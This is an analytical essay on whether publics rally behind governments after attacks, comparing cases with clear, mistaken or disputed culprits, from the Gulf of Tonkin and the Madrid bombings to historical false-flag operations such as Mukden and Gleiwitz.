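The timing of the change in satisfaction suggests that the riots mattered more. The 15 people interviewed during the first wave gave the government an average of 6.67, while the 34 interviewed during the second gave it 5.45. Van de Nes suggests that support fell because the attacks dragged on, became more professional and reached the banks. A simpler explanation is that satisfaction was highest when the riots were most recent. The fall could also be due to chance, because the samples are very small and the margin of error on the 1.22-point difference is about 1.3 points.

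The only significant result was among women, whose satisfaction rose by 1.21 points. But the thesis ran eight tests, measuring four groups' satisfaction with the government and with democracy. If the tests were independent and there were no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result would still be about one in three. The estimate for ethnic minorities was 0.476 with a standard error of 1.293, which is too imprecise to show whether they rallied.

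At least 34 of the 49 also answered after Paet had accused Russia, so they were not judging an attack by an unknown culprit. All 49 answered before Ilves admitted that Estonia did not know who was behind the attacks. Estonia is good evidence that a government can gain support when its proof is poor, because its people already had a suspect whose hostility was obvious. It can't show how they would have reacted without such a suspect.

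### The Cheonan, 2010

South Korea also had an obvious suspect, but its government gained much less. On 26 March 2010, an explosion broke the South Korean warship Cheonan in two near the disputed sea border with North Korea, killing 46 sailors. Many people immediately suspected North Korea, but South Korean officials at first warned against jumping to conclusions. On 20 May, a team of South Korean and foreign investigators announced that a North Korean torpedo had sunk the ship, and displayed torpedo parts recovered from the seabed. North Korea denied any involvement.

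Thirteen days later the governing Grand National Party did badly in local elections, despite favorable polls. It won six of the 16 most important posts (provincial governors and the mayors of the largest cities), down from 12 in 2006. The opposition had accused the president, Lee Myung-bak, of using the sinking for political gain and of risking a war. Local elections also depend on local issues, so Lee's own approval may still have risen, but any rally was too weak to prevent his party's losses.

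Many South Koreans did not trust the investigation. In a Seoul National University survey that summer, only about a third said they believed the investigators' findings. Critics asked, for example, how a handwritten mark in blue ink on the torpedo could have survived the explosion. Some of the doubters probably still considered North Korea the most likely culprit. But people who think their government is hiding something have little reason to rally behind it, even if the suspect is guilty.

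Other countries were divided too. The United States accepted the findings, while China and Russia did not. In July the UN Security Council condemned the attack without saying who had carried it out.

The pressure to retaliate was stronger after an open attack later that year, although far fewer people died than on the Cheonan. In November North Korea shelled the South Korean island of Yeonpyeong, killing four people. It claimed that the South had provoked it, but did not deny firing the shells. This time many South Koreans complained that their government had responded too weakly, and the defence minister resigned within two days.

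Certainty about the culprit is one likely reason. Others are that the shelling killed civilians as well as marines, that television showed houses burning, and that it was the second deadly incident in eight months. People also complained about the government, so certainty about the attacker can increase support for retaliation while hurting the leader who is supposed to carry it out.

### Nord Stream, 2022

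Explosions on 26 September 2022 wrecked most of the Nord Stream gas pipelines between Russia and Germany. Many Western politicians and commentators immediately suspected Russia, which had invaded Ukraine seven months earlier. Russia blamed Britain and later the United States. Suspicion shifted in March 2023, when American and German newspapers reported that the evidence pointed to a pro-Ukrainian group that had used a rented yacht.

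Sweden and Denmark closed their investigations in February 2024 without publicly naming a culprit. German prosecutors eventually sought several Ukrainians, and Italian police arrested one of them in August 2025, almost three years after the explosions. The Ukrainian government denied involvement.

The Nord Stream sabotage was unlikely to produce a rally even before the suspect changed. The explosions took place in the Baltic Sea, outside any country's territorial waters, and killed nobody. Neither pipeline was delivering gas at the time, so Germans did not lose heating or electricity. Germany was already in an energy crisis that affected its citizens far more than the explosions, so a change in the government's ratings that autumn could not safely be attributed to the sabotage.

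The case is more informative about how governments treat an unwelcome suspect. Germany left the matter to prosecutors and kept sending weapons to Ukraine. If the evidence had pointed to Russia, it would probably have strengthened the argument for sanctions. Citizens may also treat friendly and hostile suspects differently. Americans in Jardine, Porter and Shandler's survey were slower to punish an ally than a rival. Germans who supported Ukraine similarly had reasons to doubt the new accusation or to want a mild response.

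Three years of changing accusations also let people choose the culprit that suited them. People who distrusted Washington could blame the United States, while those who distrusted Moscow could go on blaming Russia. After an attack like this, most of the public can be convinced that they know who did it without agreeing on a response.

### Drones and sabotage in Europe

Governments handled similar suspicions about Russia differently in several incidents in 2025. About 20 drones entered Poland on the night of 9 September, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Poland blamed Russia the next day. Russia said it had not intended to hit targets in Poland, which is different from denying that the drones were Russian.

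Less than two weeks later, drone sightings closed Copenhagen airport for about four hours. The Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, called it a serious attack on Danish infrastructure but said only that she could not rule out Russia, which denied responsibility. In November, an explosion damaged a railway line in Poland. Within days, the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, accused two Ukrainians of carrying it out for Russian intelligence. The public had to consider two attributions at once, because the suspects came from a friendly country and their suspected employers from a hostile one.

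A rally is hard to measure after these incidents. Regression discontinuity needs a clear starting date, but the incidents came in a series, so people interviewed before one had often just heard about another. Most were also minor compared with the sinking of a warship, and a delayed flight is unlikely to change many people's opinion of a government.

The drone sightings also raised doubts about whether there had been an attack. Officials in Poland could show wreckage to the public, but airport sightings often leave nothing to examine, and some of the objects people reported across Europe that autumn turned out to be ordinary aircraft. A government that blames Russia too early for such a sighting may have to withdraw the accusation, which would make its next one harder to believe.

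## Rallies against a wrong or disputed culprit

If people rally because of what they believe about an attacker, a false accusation should produce as large a rally as a true one for as long as they believe it. Three cases offer a rough test. In 1964 the United States retaliated for an attack that never took place. In 2004 Spain's government blamed the wrong group for bombing commuter trains in Madrid. In 1999 Russia went to war after a series of apartment bombings, and people still dispute who was behind the bombings.

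### The real attack in the Gulf of Tonkin

In the summer of 1964 the United States was helping South Vietnam fight communist insurgents backed by North Vietnam. It had not openly attacked the North, but it was secretly organising commando raids on the North's coast. No Americans took part in the raids, so that the United States could deny involvement. American destroyers were sailing off the same coast to intercept North Vietnamese communications.

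Robert Hanyok's *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, a history written for the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign signals, gives the most detailed account of what the intercepts contained. On the night of 30 July, commandos fired on the island of Hon Me. On the afternoon of 2 August, three North Vietnamese torpedo boats chased the destroyer Maddox, which had been patrolling near the island. The Maddox fired three warning shots, but the Johnson administration never disclosed them and insisted that the North Vietnamese had fired first. The boats kept coming until jets from an American carrier damaged all three. At least four of the boats' sailors died, and the Maddox was left with one bullet hole.

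Everyone knew who had attacked the Maddox, but President Lyndon Johnson did not retaliate. No Americans had been hurt, and the intercepted orders were so contradictory that officials thought a local commander might have acted on impulse. Johnson sent North Vietnam a protest, ordered a second destroyer, the Turner Joy, to join the patrol, and threatened "grave consequences" if anything similar happened.

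### The attack that did not take place

Two days later, American Marines at a listening post in South Vietnam intercepted a message telling several North Vietnamese boats to prepare for "military operations". The Marines warned that an attack on the destroyers was imminent. But the message named no target, and the Vietnamese phrase translated as "military operations" can also mean a long march or voyage. A US Navy listening post in the Philippines interpreted the same message as an order to refuel a damaged boat. The Navy's version had a lower priority, so it went out about two hours after the destroyers had stopped shooting.

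The crews were therefore expecting an attack when unexplained contacts began to appear on their radar that night. The Turner Joy fired more than 300 rounds, and the two ships reported dodging over two dozen torpedoes. Their sonar operators were hearing the ships' own propellers reflected off the rudders, and each sharp turn to avoid a supposed torpedo produced the same sound again. Pilots overhead could see the destroyers' wakes but no enemy boats.

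Captain John Herrick, who commanded the patrol, soon told his superiors that the action left "many doubts" and suggested searching for wreckage in the morning. Johnson had approved air strikes by 2 p.m. Washington time, less than three hours after the shooting stopped.

The doubts worried his officials until the NSA sent them a translated message that seemed to be a North Vietnamese report on the battle. It said that "we had sacrificed two ships". Hanyok found several things wrong with it:

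- The listening post that intercepted the message had translated the key words as "two comrades".
- The NSA had run two separate messages together.
- The North Vietnamese had logged the first of them almost an hour before the supposed battle ended, so it could hardly have been a report on the outcome. It was probably about the fight on 2 August.

Hanyok concludes that there was no attack on 4 August and that the North Vietnamese navy spent the night salvaging its damaged boats. He found no sign that the White House had ordered the NSA to invent evidence. The analysts were tired and inexperienced, and they decided by what he calls a mental "coin toss" that the message referred to that night. But he accuses the agency of deliberately selecting evidence afterwards. Its official chronology of October 1964 used six of the 59 relevant intelligence reports and left out every one that suggested there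 had been no attack.

The NSA's reply to Hanyok, *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), accepts that he made a stronger case than earlier historians that the attack of 4 August never happened. Louis Giles, the agency's director of policy, wrote the reply and wanted to refute some of Hanyok's other statements, as Hanyok explains in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006). The two men therefore disagree about parts of the NSA's conduct but not about the attack.

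### How Congress and the public responded

Johnson announced the strikes on television late on 4 August and blamed North Vietnam. The next day he asked Congress for authority to use force in Southeast Asia, and Congress granted it in less than 72 hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Gulf of Tonkin Resolution*. The House voted 416 to 0 and the Senate 88 to 2.

In one poll, 85% of Americans approved of how Johnson had handled the incidents and 3% disapproved, according to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Tonkin Gulf Resolution*. A historian interviewed by The World (2017) said Johnson's approval rose 30 points overnight. His overall approval can't have risen that much, because Gallup had already put it at about 74% in June. The claim probably comes from a Harris poll in which approval of his handling of Vietnam rose from 42% to 72%. Tonkin isn't among the four rallies after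 an attack or threat that Moore lists, which is unsurprising because Johnson's overall approval had little room to rise.

The public was not paying much attention to Vietnam either. *Vietnam and the 1964 Election* (Lerner, 1995) cites a Gallup poll from May in which 63% of Americans were giving it no attention. In late August, after the strikes, 30% still had no opinion about what the United States should do there. Only about 12% had no opinion of how Johnson had handled the incidents, so some people seem to have approved of the response without having a view on the war.

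Lerner thinks the real rally over Vietnam came a year later, when Johnson sent large numbers of troops. Support for American involvement rose to 61%, from what appears to have been about 47% after the November election. Lerner argues support would have risen in 1964 if people had been following events. But the Harris figures suggest it did rise that year, at least on the narrower question of whether Johnson was handling Vietnam well.

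The Gulf of Tonkin is the clearest case of Americans rallying over a false report, but it is an imperfect test because only part of what they believed was false. North Vietnam had attacked the Maddox on 2 August, so they were right that it was hostile, even though the second attack they heard about never happened. They were also reacting to the American air strikes that followed. Nobody seems to have polled them between the two incidents, so the effects of the real attack, the false report and the retaliation on public opinion can't be separated.

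A second false alarm followed in September, when two other destroyers fired almost 300 rounds at radar contacts in the same waters and claimed to have sunk as many as five vessels. Searchers found no debris or oil. Johnson was more sceptical this time and did not retaliate, so the public had no televised accusation to rally behind.

### Did Congress believe it?

Senators who voted for the resolution later complained that Johnson had tricked them. In a student paper, *The Obligation for Patriotism*, Schwindt (2009) argues that they had political reasons to support it anyway, because an election was three months away and they felt they had to show a united front during a crisis. Schwindt notes that the two senators who voted no, Wayne Morse and Ernest Gruening, both lost their seats. But they lost them in 1968, four years after the vote, so this is weak evidence that voters punished them for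 it.

Lerner also doubts that Johnson hid the purpose of the resolution. During the debate, Senator John Cooper asked whether it would let the president use force that could lead to war. J. William Fulbright, who was steering it through the Senate, said he would interpret it that way.

This shows that senators understood the powers they were granting, but they could still have been wrong about the attack. If Schwindt is right, many would have voted the same way even if they had private doubts about 4 August, because opposing the president seemed riskier than trusting him. In that case, politicians' unity is a poor measure of what they believe, although the public may take it as confirming the accusation.

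### Doubts that came too late

Within a few years, magazines were publishing conflicting accounts by the destroyers' crews. In February 1968, Fulbright's committee held hearings on the incident. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, called the signals intelligence "unimpeachable", but many senators were unconvinced. The NSA maintained that the attack had happened until it released Hanyok's study in 2005, 41 years after the incident. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, cites a New York Times report that senior officials had resisted releasing the study because they feared comparisons with the flawed intelligence on Iraq.

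By the time of the hearings, Johnson had lost much of the public's trust. His Gallup approval fell from 70% in mid-1965 to below 40% in 1967. That year, almost 70% of Americans told Gallup that his administration had not been completely honest about Vietnam. A Harris survey attributed his decline mainly to doubts about his credibility, particularly on when the war would end and on sending troops. The Tonkin revelations probably deepened this distrust, but they came too late to have started it.

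### Madrid, March 2004

On the morning of 11 March 2004, three days before Spain's general election, ten bombs exploded on four commuter trains in Madrid, killing 191 people. Politicians of all the main parties immediately suspected ETA, a Basque separatist group that had killed more than 800 people since the 1960s. Their suspicion was reasonable, because police had stopped an ETA attempt to bomb a train in Madrid the previous December and had caught a van carrying ETA explosives towards the city in February. Early on the afternoon of the attacks, the interior minister, Ángel Acebes, said he had no doubt that ETA was responsible.

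Evidence against this appeared within hours. Police found a van containing detonators and a tape of verses from the Koran. Acebes announced the discovery that evening but still treated ETA as the main suspect. ETA denied the attack on 12 March. The next day police arrested several suspects, three of them Moroccan, and found a video in which a man claimed the bombing for al-Qaeda. By then thousands were protesting outside the offices of the governing People's Party, accusing it of hiding the truth. A Spanish court later convicted Islamists and found no evidence that ETA had taken part.

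The People's Party had led in most polls before the bombing but lost the election, with about 38% of the vote to the Socialists' 43%.

Spaniards united after the attack, and millions marched against terrorism on 12 March. Many of them shouted "Who did it?" But the marchers were not necessarily supporting the government. No good approval poll covers those three days, so it is impossible to know whether the government gained support while most people still blamed ETA.

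Earlier ETA attacks suggest that any gain would have been small. *Using a natural experiment to estimate the electoral consequences of terrorist attacks* uses surveys that happened to be under way during eight ETA attacks between 1989 and 1997. The attacks made people more likely to say they would vote, but did not detectably change support for the governing party. Spaniards had lived with ETA for decades, so another attack may not have given them a reason to change their minds about the government.

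### Measuring the effect on the vote

Studies that relied on asking people afterwards reach contradictory conclusions about whether the bombing changed the election, according to *Voting after the Bombings* (Montalvo, 2011). People may not remember how they intended to vote before the attack, and some may not want to admit that it influenced them.

Montalvo used votes instead. In a working version of the study, *Voting after the bombing* (2006), he explains that Spaniards living abroad had voted before the attack, so it couldn't have influenced them. This allows a difference-in-differences estimate:

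effect = (change in Spain from 2000 to 2004) − (change among early voters abroad from 2000 to 2004)

In an invented example, if the governing party's share of the vote fell by two points among early voters abroad and by seven points in Spain, the estimated effect of the attack would be a loss of five points. If people abroad are always more conservative or more left-wing than people at home, that constant difference cancels out. But the method assumes that both groups' votes would have changed by the same amount without the bombing.

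Montalvo found that the attack had an important effect on the election result. His estimate can't show why, because the early voters missed everything that happened after they voted, including the bombing, the accusation against ETA, the arrests, the protests and the end of the campaign.

The government's defeat has two main explanations. One is the Iraq war, which the government had joined against the wishes of about nine in ten Spaniards. Voters may have concluded that joining it had made Spain a target, in which case the People's Party might have lost even if it had blamed Islamists from the start. The other is that voters were punishing the government for insisting that ETA was responsible. In that case, it might have survived by admitting that it didn't know who was.

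The Elcano Royal Institute's *War, Terrorism and Elections* concludes that the election result required an existing desire for change, the intervention in Iraq and the attacks. It gives the handling of blame a secondary role, arguing that the manipulation of information, both by the government and against it, reinforced the other causes. But a single election can't prove that each of these causes was necessary, because nobody can observe how Spaniards would have voted after the same bombing with a more candid response.

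The institute also estimates that the attacks led 1.7 million people to vote who had not planned to. The Socialists won by about 1.26 million votes. If the two parties would otherwise have tied, the new voters alone could have produced that lead only by favouring the Socialists almost seven to one. The People's Party had been ahead, so some people must also have switched sides or stayed at home.

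### The Russian apartment bombings

In September 1999, bombs destroyed apartment buildings in three Russian cities within two weeks. TheCollector's *The 1999 Apartment Bombings in Russia* reports 64 deaths in Buynaksk on 4 September, 106 in Moscow on 9 September and more than 100 in another Moscow building on 13 September. A truck bomb in Volgodonsk on 16 September killed at least 17 more people.

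Officials soon blamed fighters based in Chechnya, which had won practical independence from Russia in a war that ended in 1996. The accusation was easy to believe because Chechen-led fighters had invaded neighbouring Dagestan in August. An anonymous caller claimed responsibility on behalf of an unknown group, but the commanders Russia suspected denied involvement. Russian aircraft began bombing the Chechen capital on 23 September, and ground troops followed a week later.

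Vladimir Putin had become prime minister in August, when few Russians knew him. His ratings then rose steeply on every measure.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Approval, according to the Levada Center | 31% (August 1999) | 84% (January 2000) |
| Popularity in a survey of 6,000 Russians | 1.7% (mid-September) | 13.7% (13 October) |
| Support among active voters, according to the Public Opinion Foundation | 1% (third week of August) | 18% (second week of October) |

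The approval figures come from CNN (2019), and the smaller figures come from Jamestown Foundation's *Putin's Popularity Rising in Current Polls*, which compares them with those of Putin's rivals. The smaller figures appear to show whom people favoured as the next president. The two sets differ so much because someone could approve of the new prime minister and still prefer another candidate for president.

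Putin's 53-point rise in approval was larger than George W. Bush's 35-point rise after September 11, but it took five months rather than about a week. Putin's approval also had more room to rise. Many Russians probably had no opinion of him in August, so part of the rise came from people getting to know him.

The pollster Alexander Oslon considered the bombings the turning point. In the Wilson Center's *A Pollster's Perspective on the Putin Phenomenon*, he says that tens of millions of Russians were afraid in their own homes at the same time and that nothing else in the 1990s had a comparable effect. *Putin's Path to Victory* quotes Sergei Kovalyov, a member of parliament and human rights activist, who wrote in February 2000 that almost nobody dared to talk about a peaceful settlement with Chechnya any more.

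The survey of 6,000 people suggests that fear was not enough to make Putin a strong candidate. His popularity was only 1.7% around mid-September, after at least one Moscow building had been destroyed. Most of the increase came over the next month, as Russia went to war. Jamestown Foundation's *Will Depend on Chechnya Success and Kremlin Imprimatur*, published that October, predicted that his popularity would last only if the army kept winning with few casualties and the economy improved.

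Putin's popularity lasted far longer than a typical rally. CNN reports that his approval never fell below 60% over the next two decades, although The Moscow Times' *Putin's Popularity Not Oil Dependent* mentions a significant drop after the submarine Kursk sank in August 2000. The bombings can help explain how he became popular, but not why he remained so years later.

### Who bombed the apartments?

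According to Russian investigators, Islamist commanders in Chechnya ordered the bombings, and men from elsewhere in the North Caucasus carried them out. A Moscow court sentenced two of these men to life in prison in 2004. Neither was Chechen, so even the official account only partly supports what many Russians believed in September 1999. The commanders had a plausible motive, since Russian forces were attacking their fighters and allies in Dagestan when the bombings began.

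Critics of the official account suspect the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, which Putin had led until August. The American Interest's *How Putin Became President* (2016) says that the crime remains unsolved and that what evidence exists points to the FSB and the Kremlin leadership. Much of the suspicion comes from an incident in the city of Ryazan. On 22 September, residents found sacks connected to a detonator in the basement of their building, and a police test indicated explosives. Local police traced suspects to the FSB. On 24 September, the FSB's director announced that the sacks had contained sugar and that his officers had been running a training exercise.

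The Ryazan incident is hard to explain innocently, but it doesn't prove who destroyed the other buildings. Kovalyov, who later headed an unofficial commission on the bombings, told RFE/RL that they had been "advantageous" to Putin. This is evidence of a motive, but many innocent politicians have benefited from an attack. The Russian parliament refused to set up its own inquiry, which kept the official account from being properly tested and gave critics another reason to doubt it.

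The uncertainty over who was responsible makes the bombings useful for studying what causes a rally. According to The American Interest, Russians had opposed further involvement in Chechnya until the bombings. They then supported a war against Chechnya before a court had heard any evidence, so their support could have been based on their beliefs about the culprit and on the invasion of Dagestan, but not on proof.

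### Why Spain was different

The three governments behaved similarly at first, as the table shows, but only Spain's lost support.

| | Gulf of Tonkin | Madrid | Russian apartments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials named a culprit | Same day | Same day | Within days |
| Political leaders | Almost unanimous | Agreed at first, then divided | Few spoke against war |
| Fit with existing fears | North Vietnam had attacked two days earlier | ETA had killed for decades | Chechen-led fighters had just invaded Dagestan |
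| Public evidence against the accusation | Within a few years | Same day | About two weeks after the first Moscow bombing |
| Result | Approval of Johnson's Vietnam policy rose by about 30 points | Government lost the election | Putin's approval rose by 53 points in five months |

How quickly contrary evidence appeared explains the difference better than the speed of the accusation or its fit with existing fears, neither of which can explain it. But Russians also had reasons for doubt while Putin's ratings were still rising. Newspapers were reporting on Ryazan in September, and an independent television channel broadcast a debate about it two days before Putin won the presidential election in March 2000.

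One reason may be that Spaniards found al-Qaeda easy to accept as the new suspect. It had threatened countries that fought in Iraq, and it soon appeared to claim the attack. Russians who rejected the official account would have had to consider that their own security service had murdered hundreds of people. Many would want much stronger evidence before believing that, and few prominent politicians or national broadcasters encouraged them to look for it during a war. In Spain, the opposition and much of the press were free to demand answers from the government, and voters could act on their doubts in an election three days after the attack.

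The cases support the claim that a rally depends more on whom people believe responsible than on who was responsible. But a believed culprit is not enough to produce a rally if people also think that the government provoked the attack or lied about it. By election day, many Spaniards had correctly identified a foreign attacker, yet they voted the government out. No polls in the three countries tracked the same people's beliefs about the culprit and their support for the government, so it is impossible to say how much of either rise in support came from the accusation rather than from the military action that followed.

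A leader who blames the wrong culprit also risks being contradicted if investigators find the real one. But the rallies in Moore's table that followed an attack or threat before 2001 lasted only four to seven months, and Johnson's accusation survived for years. A leader who wants support for a quick retaliation may therefore have little to fear from an honest investigation that takes a year. The risk is much greater when an election is three days away and evidence such as a van containing detonators can surface before the vote.

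## False-flag operations and planted evidence

Johnson's officials misread intercepted messages, and Spain's government wrongly blamed a group that had recently tried to bomb a train. In a false-flag operation, someone deliberately causes this kind of mistake by arranging a real or staged attack so that somebody else gets the blame.

False-flag operations are of two kinds. In a staged pretext, a government or army fakes an enemy attack to rally its own people. In a framing attack, an outsider attacks one party so that the victim will blame another. The 1999 Russian apartment bombings would count as a staged pretext if critics of the official account are right. The false report of an attack in the Gulf of Tonkin in 1964 fits neither kind, because nobody arranged the report.

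A staged pretext succeeds if enough people at home believe it, or at least don't object, until the war is under way. The government behind it usually controls the investigation and often the press, so it can suppress contrary evidence as long as it stays in power. It may suffer little harm if people abroad don't believe the pretext.

A framing attack is harder to sustain because it has to fool the victim, who has investigators and a strong motive to find the culprit. It succeeds fully only if the victim punishes the wrong party, but it can succeed partly if doubt about the culprit delays the victim's response or divides its allies.

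### Mukden, 1931

Japan's Kwantung Army guarded a Japanese-owned railway in Manchuria, in north-eastern China. On the night of 18 September 1931, one of its officers set off a small explosion on the line near Mukden (now Shenyang), close to a Chinese barracks. The army blamed Chinese troops and attacked the barracks within an hour and a half. Five months later it controlled Manchuria.

The plotters had to win over their own government as well as the public, since the foreign minister, Kijuro Shidehara, wanted good relations with China. They kept their secret badly, according to *Japanese Aggression Against China*, part of the judgment of the International Military Tribunal for the Far East, which tried Japan's leaders after the Second World War. Shidehara heard rumours and protested, and the war minister sent a general to Mukden to stop the plot. The general later told a friend that he had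 no wish to interfere. He let the plotters take him to an inn, where geisha entertained him while he listened to the gunfire.

A company commander in a nearby mining town had told local people beforehand that his men might have to leave on the 18th. According to the defence, he explained that he had guessed the date of a surprise Chinese attack, but the judges rejected this explanation.

The explosion was unconvincing. It broke a piece of rail, but a train passed over the gap soon afterwards and reached Mukden on time.

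Nobody polled a representative sample of the Japanese public in 1931, so the evidence about opinion comes largely from the press. *The Reporter*, a study of Japanese war journalism, says the major newspapers stirred up a war frenzy to gain rural readers and a bigger share of the national market. Even children's magazines supported the takeover, according to the University of Manchester's *Children, education and war, 1931-1945*. *Grassroots Fascism* describes support for the war as a fever that spread quickly but passed once the fighting subsided, which sounds like a rally effect.

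It is less clear that the explosion caused the war fever. That summer Chinese soldiers had killed a Japanese captain who was on a secret mission in Manchuria, and the IMTFE judges found that the press had repeatedly called for force in response. The historian Yoko Kato cites a survey from July 1931, two months before the explosion, in which 88% of students at Tokyo Imperial University thought using force in Manchuria would be justified. Students at one elite university can't be taken to represent the whole country.

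Times Higher Education's *Imperial gambit, modern game*, a review of Louise Young's history of the Japanese empire in Manchuria, also warns against imagining that a cynical state manipulated a passive public into hysteria. Many Japanese were desperate for a solution to the country's problems and hoped to find it in Manchuria. The staged attack probably changed fewer minds than it appeared to and mainly gave the army an excuse to act.

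The Chinese government did not believe the accusation and appealed to the League of Nations the next day. But knowing who had attacked did not make the Chinese public support its leaders. Zhang Xueliang, who governed Manchuria, had ordered his troops not to resist, and newspapers mocked him as "General Nonresistance".

The League sent a commission led by the British politician Lord Lytton, which published its report on 2 October 1932, 380 days after the explosion. *Manchurian Dispute*, a newspaper summary from that year, says the report gave both sides' versions of events and concluded that the Japanese operations were not legitimate self-defence, though officers on the spot might have thought they were defending themselves. The commissioners did not say who had caused the explosion, although an American diplomat reported that none of them privately doubted Japan's guilt.

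A League committee repeated these conclusions in February 1933. According to the United Press Association's *Japan in Manchuria*, the committee added that even legitimate self-defence would not have released Japan from its obligations to the League. Foreign governments could therefore condemn the invasion without deciding who had blown up the railway. The League's Assembly condemned it by 42 votes to one, and Japan left the League.

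Most Japanese people heard a different account of the explosion and did not learn the truth until after the country's defeat in 1945. The Evening Post's *Lytton Report* (1932) quotes a colonel in the War Office's press bureau who said that the clever wording of the commission's report concealed a cowardly attack on Japan. In its official reply, the Japanese Government complained that the commission had ignored information from "unimpeachable sources", such as the government's own representatives.

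### Gleiwitz and Mainila, 1939

Germany staged about two dozen incidents on its border with Poland just before invading. In the best known, SS men posing as Poles seized a radio station in the German town of Gleiwitz (now Gliwice, Poland) on the evening of 31 August 1939 and broadcast a short message in Polish. They left behind the body of Franciszek Honiok, a local man they had murdered to make the raid look real.

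The main audience for the Gleiwitz operation was the German public. For months, newspapers had been telling them that Poles were persecuting the German minority. Adolf Hitler did not mention Gleiwitz when he announced the war the next day, but he claimed that Polish soldiers had fired on German territory. He had told his generals in August that he would provide a propaganda reason for the war, and that it did not matter whether anyone found it plausible, because nobody would question the victor afterwards.

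The evidence about German opinion is limited because nobody could poll Germans freely. Most of what historians know comes from police informers, diaries and foreign visitors. The American journalist William Shirer found Berliners apathetic on the first day of the war. The historian Ian Kershaw describes a public that did not want to fight but largely accepted that Germany's enemies had forced the war on it. If Kershaw is right, the propaganda led people to tolerate the war without making them enthusiastic. Gleiwitz was one story among many, so nobody can say how much it contributed.

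Poland knew the accusation was false. Some foreign newspapers printed the German account of the raid, but the British and French governments had promised to defend Poland and declared war on 3 September. If Hitler hoped the staged incidents would give them an excuse to stay out, the plan failed. Alfred Naujocks, who had led the raid, described it in a sworn statement for the Nuremberg trials in 1945.

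The Soviet Union used a similar pretext against Finland. On 26 November 1939, it claimed that Finnish artillery had shelled the Soviet border village of Mainila, killing four soldiers. Finnish observers had heard the shots come from the Soviet side, and the Finnish army had already moved its guns out of range. Finland proposed a joint investigation. The Soviet government refused, renounced the two countries' non-aggression pact and invaded on 30 November.

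Soviet newspapers reported meetings at which workers demanded a firm response, but the Communist Party organised those meetings, and anyone who disagreed in public risked arrest. The reports show what the government wanted people to say, so it is hard to know how many believed it.

The false accusation and the invasion that followed helped to unite Finland. Finns had fought a civil war in 1918, and the Soviet leadership set up a puppet government in the hope that Finnish workers would support it, but few did. The Social Democrats backed the war effort, and in January 1940 the employers' federation formally recognised the trade unions as negotiating partners. The League of Nations expelled the Soviet Union 18 days after the shelling.

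Some people in Germany and the Soviet Union surely believed these stories, but their governments could have gone to war anyway. A staged pretext matters more where leaders need the consent of voters or a parliament. Such leaders also have less control over the press, so the staging is harder to keep secret.

### Framing attacks

Framing attacks tend to unravel sooner, as the table shows, although a formal accusation may take years.

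| Attack | Intended scapegoat | Time until the false trail publicly weakened | Time until a formal accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firebombs in Egypt, 1954 | Local Islamists, communists or nationalists | Three weeks | Five months (trial in Cairo) |
| TV5Monde, 2015 | Islamic State | Two months | Ten years (France) |
| Winter Olympics, 2018 | North Korea | 15 days | Two years and eight months (United States and Britain) |

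In the summer of 1954, Israeli military intelligence used a group of Egyptian Jews to plant small firebombs in Egyptian, American and British-owned buildings in Egypt, including libraries and cinemas. The plotters hoped mainly to convince the British government that Egypt was too unstable for British troops to leave the Suez Canal.

The bombs did little damage, so there was no great public outcry for the plotters to exploit. On 23 July a device caught fire in an agent's pocket outside a cinema in Alexandria, and the police arrested him and then the rest of the group. Four days later Britain and Egypt reached a preliminary agreement on withdrawing British troops, which the operation had been meant to prevent.

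The Israeli public was misled for much longer than the Egyptian authorities. Prime Minister Moshe Sharett, who had not known of the operation in advance, told parliament that the defendants faced a show trial based on false charges. Many Israelis believed that Egypt was persecuting innocent Jews, especially after it executed two of the defendants in January 1955. Pinhas Lavon, the defence minister after whom the affair is named, resigned a few weeks later, but military censorship kept most of the story out of the newspapers for years. Israel did not officially honour the surviving agents until 2005.

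This case suggests that an attacker can keep its public support at home after a false flag is exposed. Israelis heard an implausible accusation from an enemy government, and it made many of them angry at Egypt. People whose country is accused have an obvious reason to prefer its denial.

Hackers took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air on the night of 8 April 2015 and posted messages on its social media accounts in the name of a "CyberCaliphate" that supported Islamic State. The claim was easy to believe because jihadists had murdered staff of the magazine Charlie Hebdo and shoppers at a Jewish supermarket in Paris three months earlier. Ministers spoke of terrorism, and the Paris prosecutor's anti-terrorism section opened the investigation.

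In June, French journalists reported that investigators now suspected a Russian hacking group, and the security company FireEye described links between that group and the "CyberCaliphate" website. The French government did not publicly blame Russia's GRU until April 2025.

No well-known poll shows how many French people believed the claim by Islamic State supporters or how many later changed their minds. Nobody had died, and France was already bombing Islamic State in Iraq, so even a firm belief in its guilt would have done little to change French policy. It is also unclear whether the hackers wanted France to retaliate against anyone or just wanted to hide.

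A cyberattack disrupted the Winter Olympics' website and wireless network during the opening ceremony in Pyeongchang, South Korea, on 9 February 2018. The hackers had planted traces in the malware that resembled the work of North Korean hackers, and other details suggested China. The organisers confirmed the attack but refused to say who was behind it, so the public heard competing theories from security companies and no official attribution.

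The false trail to North Korea was politically weak, because the country was taking part in the Games and its leader's sister attended the ceremony. Russia had a clearer motive, since the International Olympic Committee had punished it for doping by barring its team from competing under the Russian flag. Two days before the ceremony, Russia's foreign ministry predicted that Western media would soon find "Russian fingerprints" on attacks against the Games.

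On 24 February the Washington Post reported that American intelligence officials blamed the GRU. In March the security company Kaspersky published technical evidence that someone had forged the most convincing trace pointing to North Korea. American prosecutors charged six GRU officers in October 2020, and Britain accused the GRU on the same day.

South Korea never retaliated against the North for the attack, so the planted evidence failed as an attempt to frame the North. But it may have helped the hackers by confusing investigators and giving Russia another suspect to point to. In an interview published by the Carnegie Endowment (2017), the researcher Tim Maurer agreed that a state might even want an attack to look like a clumsy false flag, to send a signal to another state. If so, planted evidence doesn't prove that the attacker expected it to fool everyone.

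### Why exposed false flags protect guilty attackers

Once people know that attackers plant evidence, real evidence becomes less persuasive. Suppose country X and some other attacker are equally likely to have carried out an attack, and investigators find traces typical of X. These traces appear in 80% of X's own attacks and, by coincidence, in 5% of attacks by others. The probability that X is guilty is then 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.05), or about 94%.

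If other attackers imitate X, so that the same traces appear in 30% of their attacks, the probability that X is responsible falls to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.30), or about 73%. A citizen who requires 75% certainty to support retaliation would no longer support it, even when X is guilty, so X benefits whether or not it plants evidence itself.

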